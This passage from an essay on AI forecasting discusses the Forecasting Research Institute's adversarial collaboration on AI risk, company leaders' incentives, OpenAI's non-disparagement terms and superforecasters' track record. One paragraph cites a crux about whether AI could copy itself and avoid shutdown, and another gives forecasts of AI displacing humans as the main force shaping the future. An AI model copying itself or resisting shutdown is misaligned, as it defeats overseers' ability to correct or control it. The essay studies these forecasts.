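The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive discussion that Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues tried in 2023. They recruited 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about it. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked to each other by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

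Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments weren't the reason they had changed their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement.

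The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds, preferably ones that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But on average they expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two sides by only about 1.2 points. Faster progress on ordinary tests was not a strong crux, so the surprises Todd describes may have done little to reduce the disagreement.

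Both sides thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 (90% among sceptics and 88% among the worried). They disagreed about what would follow. The worried participants' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried participants' 40%. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

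Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers could be sensible, because a respected colleague who changes position has probably learned something, or it could reflect reluctance to stand alone. One reader of the results thought the worried group had more to lose by changing its mind, since people who work on AI safety are among the most important people in history if they are right. The reader accepted that superforecasters might also have biases.

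### Pressure on what AI researchers say

Contracts are better evidence of pressure than guesses about motives. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. The agreements gave former staff a strong reason to keep quiet, but they applied more to criticism of the company than to forecasts of AI progress. We also can't tell from them whether anyone's private opinion changed.

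University researchers who warn about advanced AI have faced public hostility. *Big bang, low bar* describes an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed such warnings as fearmongering and suggested that they helped technology companies attract investment. But one editorial doesn't show that academics changed their views or hid them. An anonymous survey like the one of psychology professors would be better evidence, especially if it had separate questions about the speed of AI progress and the dangers of AI.

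### Insight or optimism?

Company leaders came closest in Todd's ranking and have the most money at stake, but their forecasts could be better because of what they know. They see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones. Like stock analysts, they also gain from optimism, because a promised breakthrough attracts investors and staff, and a missed date may do them little harm. The ranking therefore doesn't clearly show that people judge better when they suffer for their errors.

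A commenter on Todd's earlier article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, recommended treating company leaders' statements as "a weak data point" because of their incentives, and listening to outside experts and superforecasters. Over the next 18 months, that advice would have made most forecasts worse. The commenter was right about the incentives, but biased people who are well informed can still be more accurate than unbiased people who know little.

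Todd's record covers a single period in which AI mostly progressed faster than people expected. A leader who predicted a breakthrough every year, whatever the evidence, would have looked perceptive. We could tell insight from habitual optimism if progress slowed and some leaders had predicted it, or if the same person correctly predicted that some things would happen fast and others slowly. Todd did the second to some extent. He predicted rapid progress in AI's abilities but said most of the economy would continue as normal for a while, and so far AI has had no large effects on employment or economic growth.

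The superforecasters' results suggest that scoring people is not enough. They had excellent records on world politics and a reputation for accuracy to protect, but they did worse on AI than specialists who had never had to prove their accuracy in that way. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well when little changes. In the extinction tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did better than the typical participant. But forecasters who rely on past frequencies will be slow to recognise a technology that is speeding up.

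The superforecasters disagreed widely with one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, their median forecast for AI's score on a set of hard programming problems by 2030 was low, but the most optimistic quarter expected at least 60%. Given this disagreement, a shared method seems a likelier explanation for the low median than the fear of being the only one wrong, which herding models predict would make forecasters cautious.

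The record is a weaker test of peer reputation. The AI researchers who expected a major maths problem to remain unsolved until about 2054 were badly wrong, but nobody's reputation depended on one answer in a survey of more than 1,000 people. However, specialists beat superforecasters on AI in the tournament, so knowledge of the subject evidently helped.

Feedback may also have helped. Todd says he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025, after seeing the early results, and that his forecasts were more accurate from then on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in 2026, the LEAP panel repeated a question it had answered in 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Comparing the two sets of answers can show whether other forecasters also changed their minds, but it is too early to know whether they were right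 to do so.
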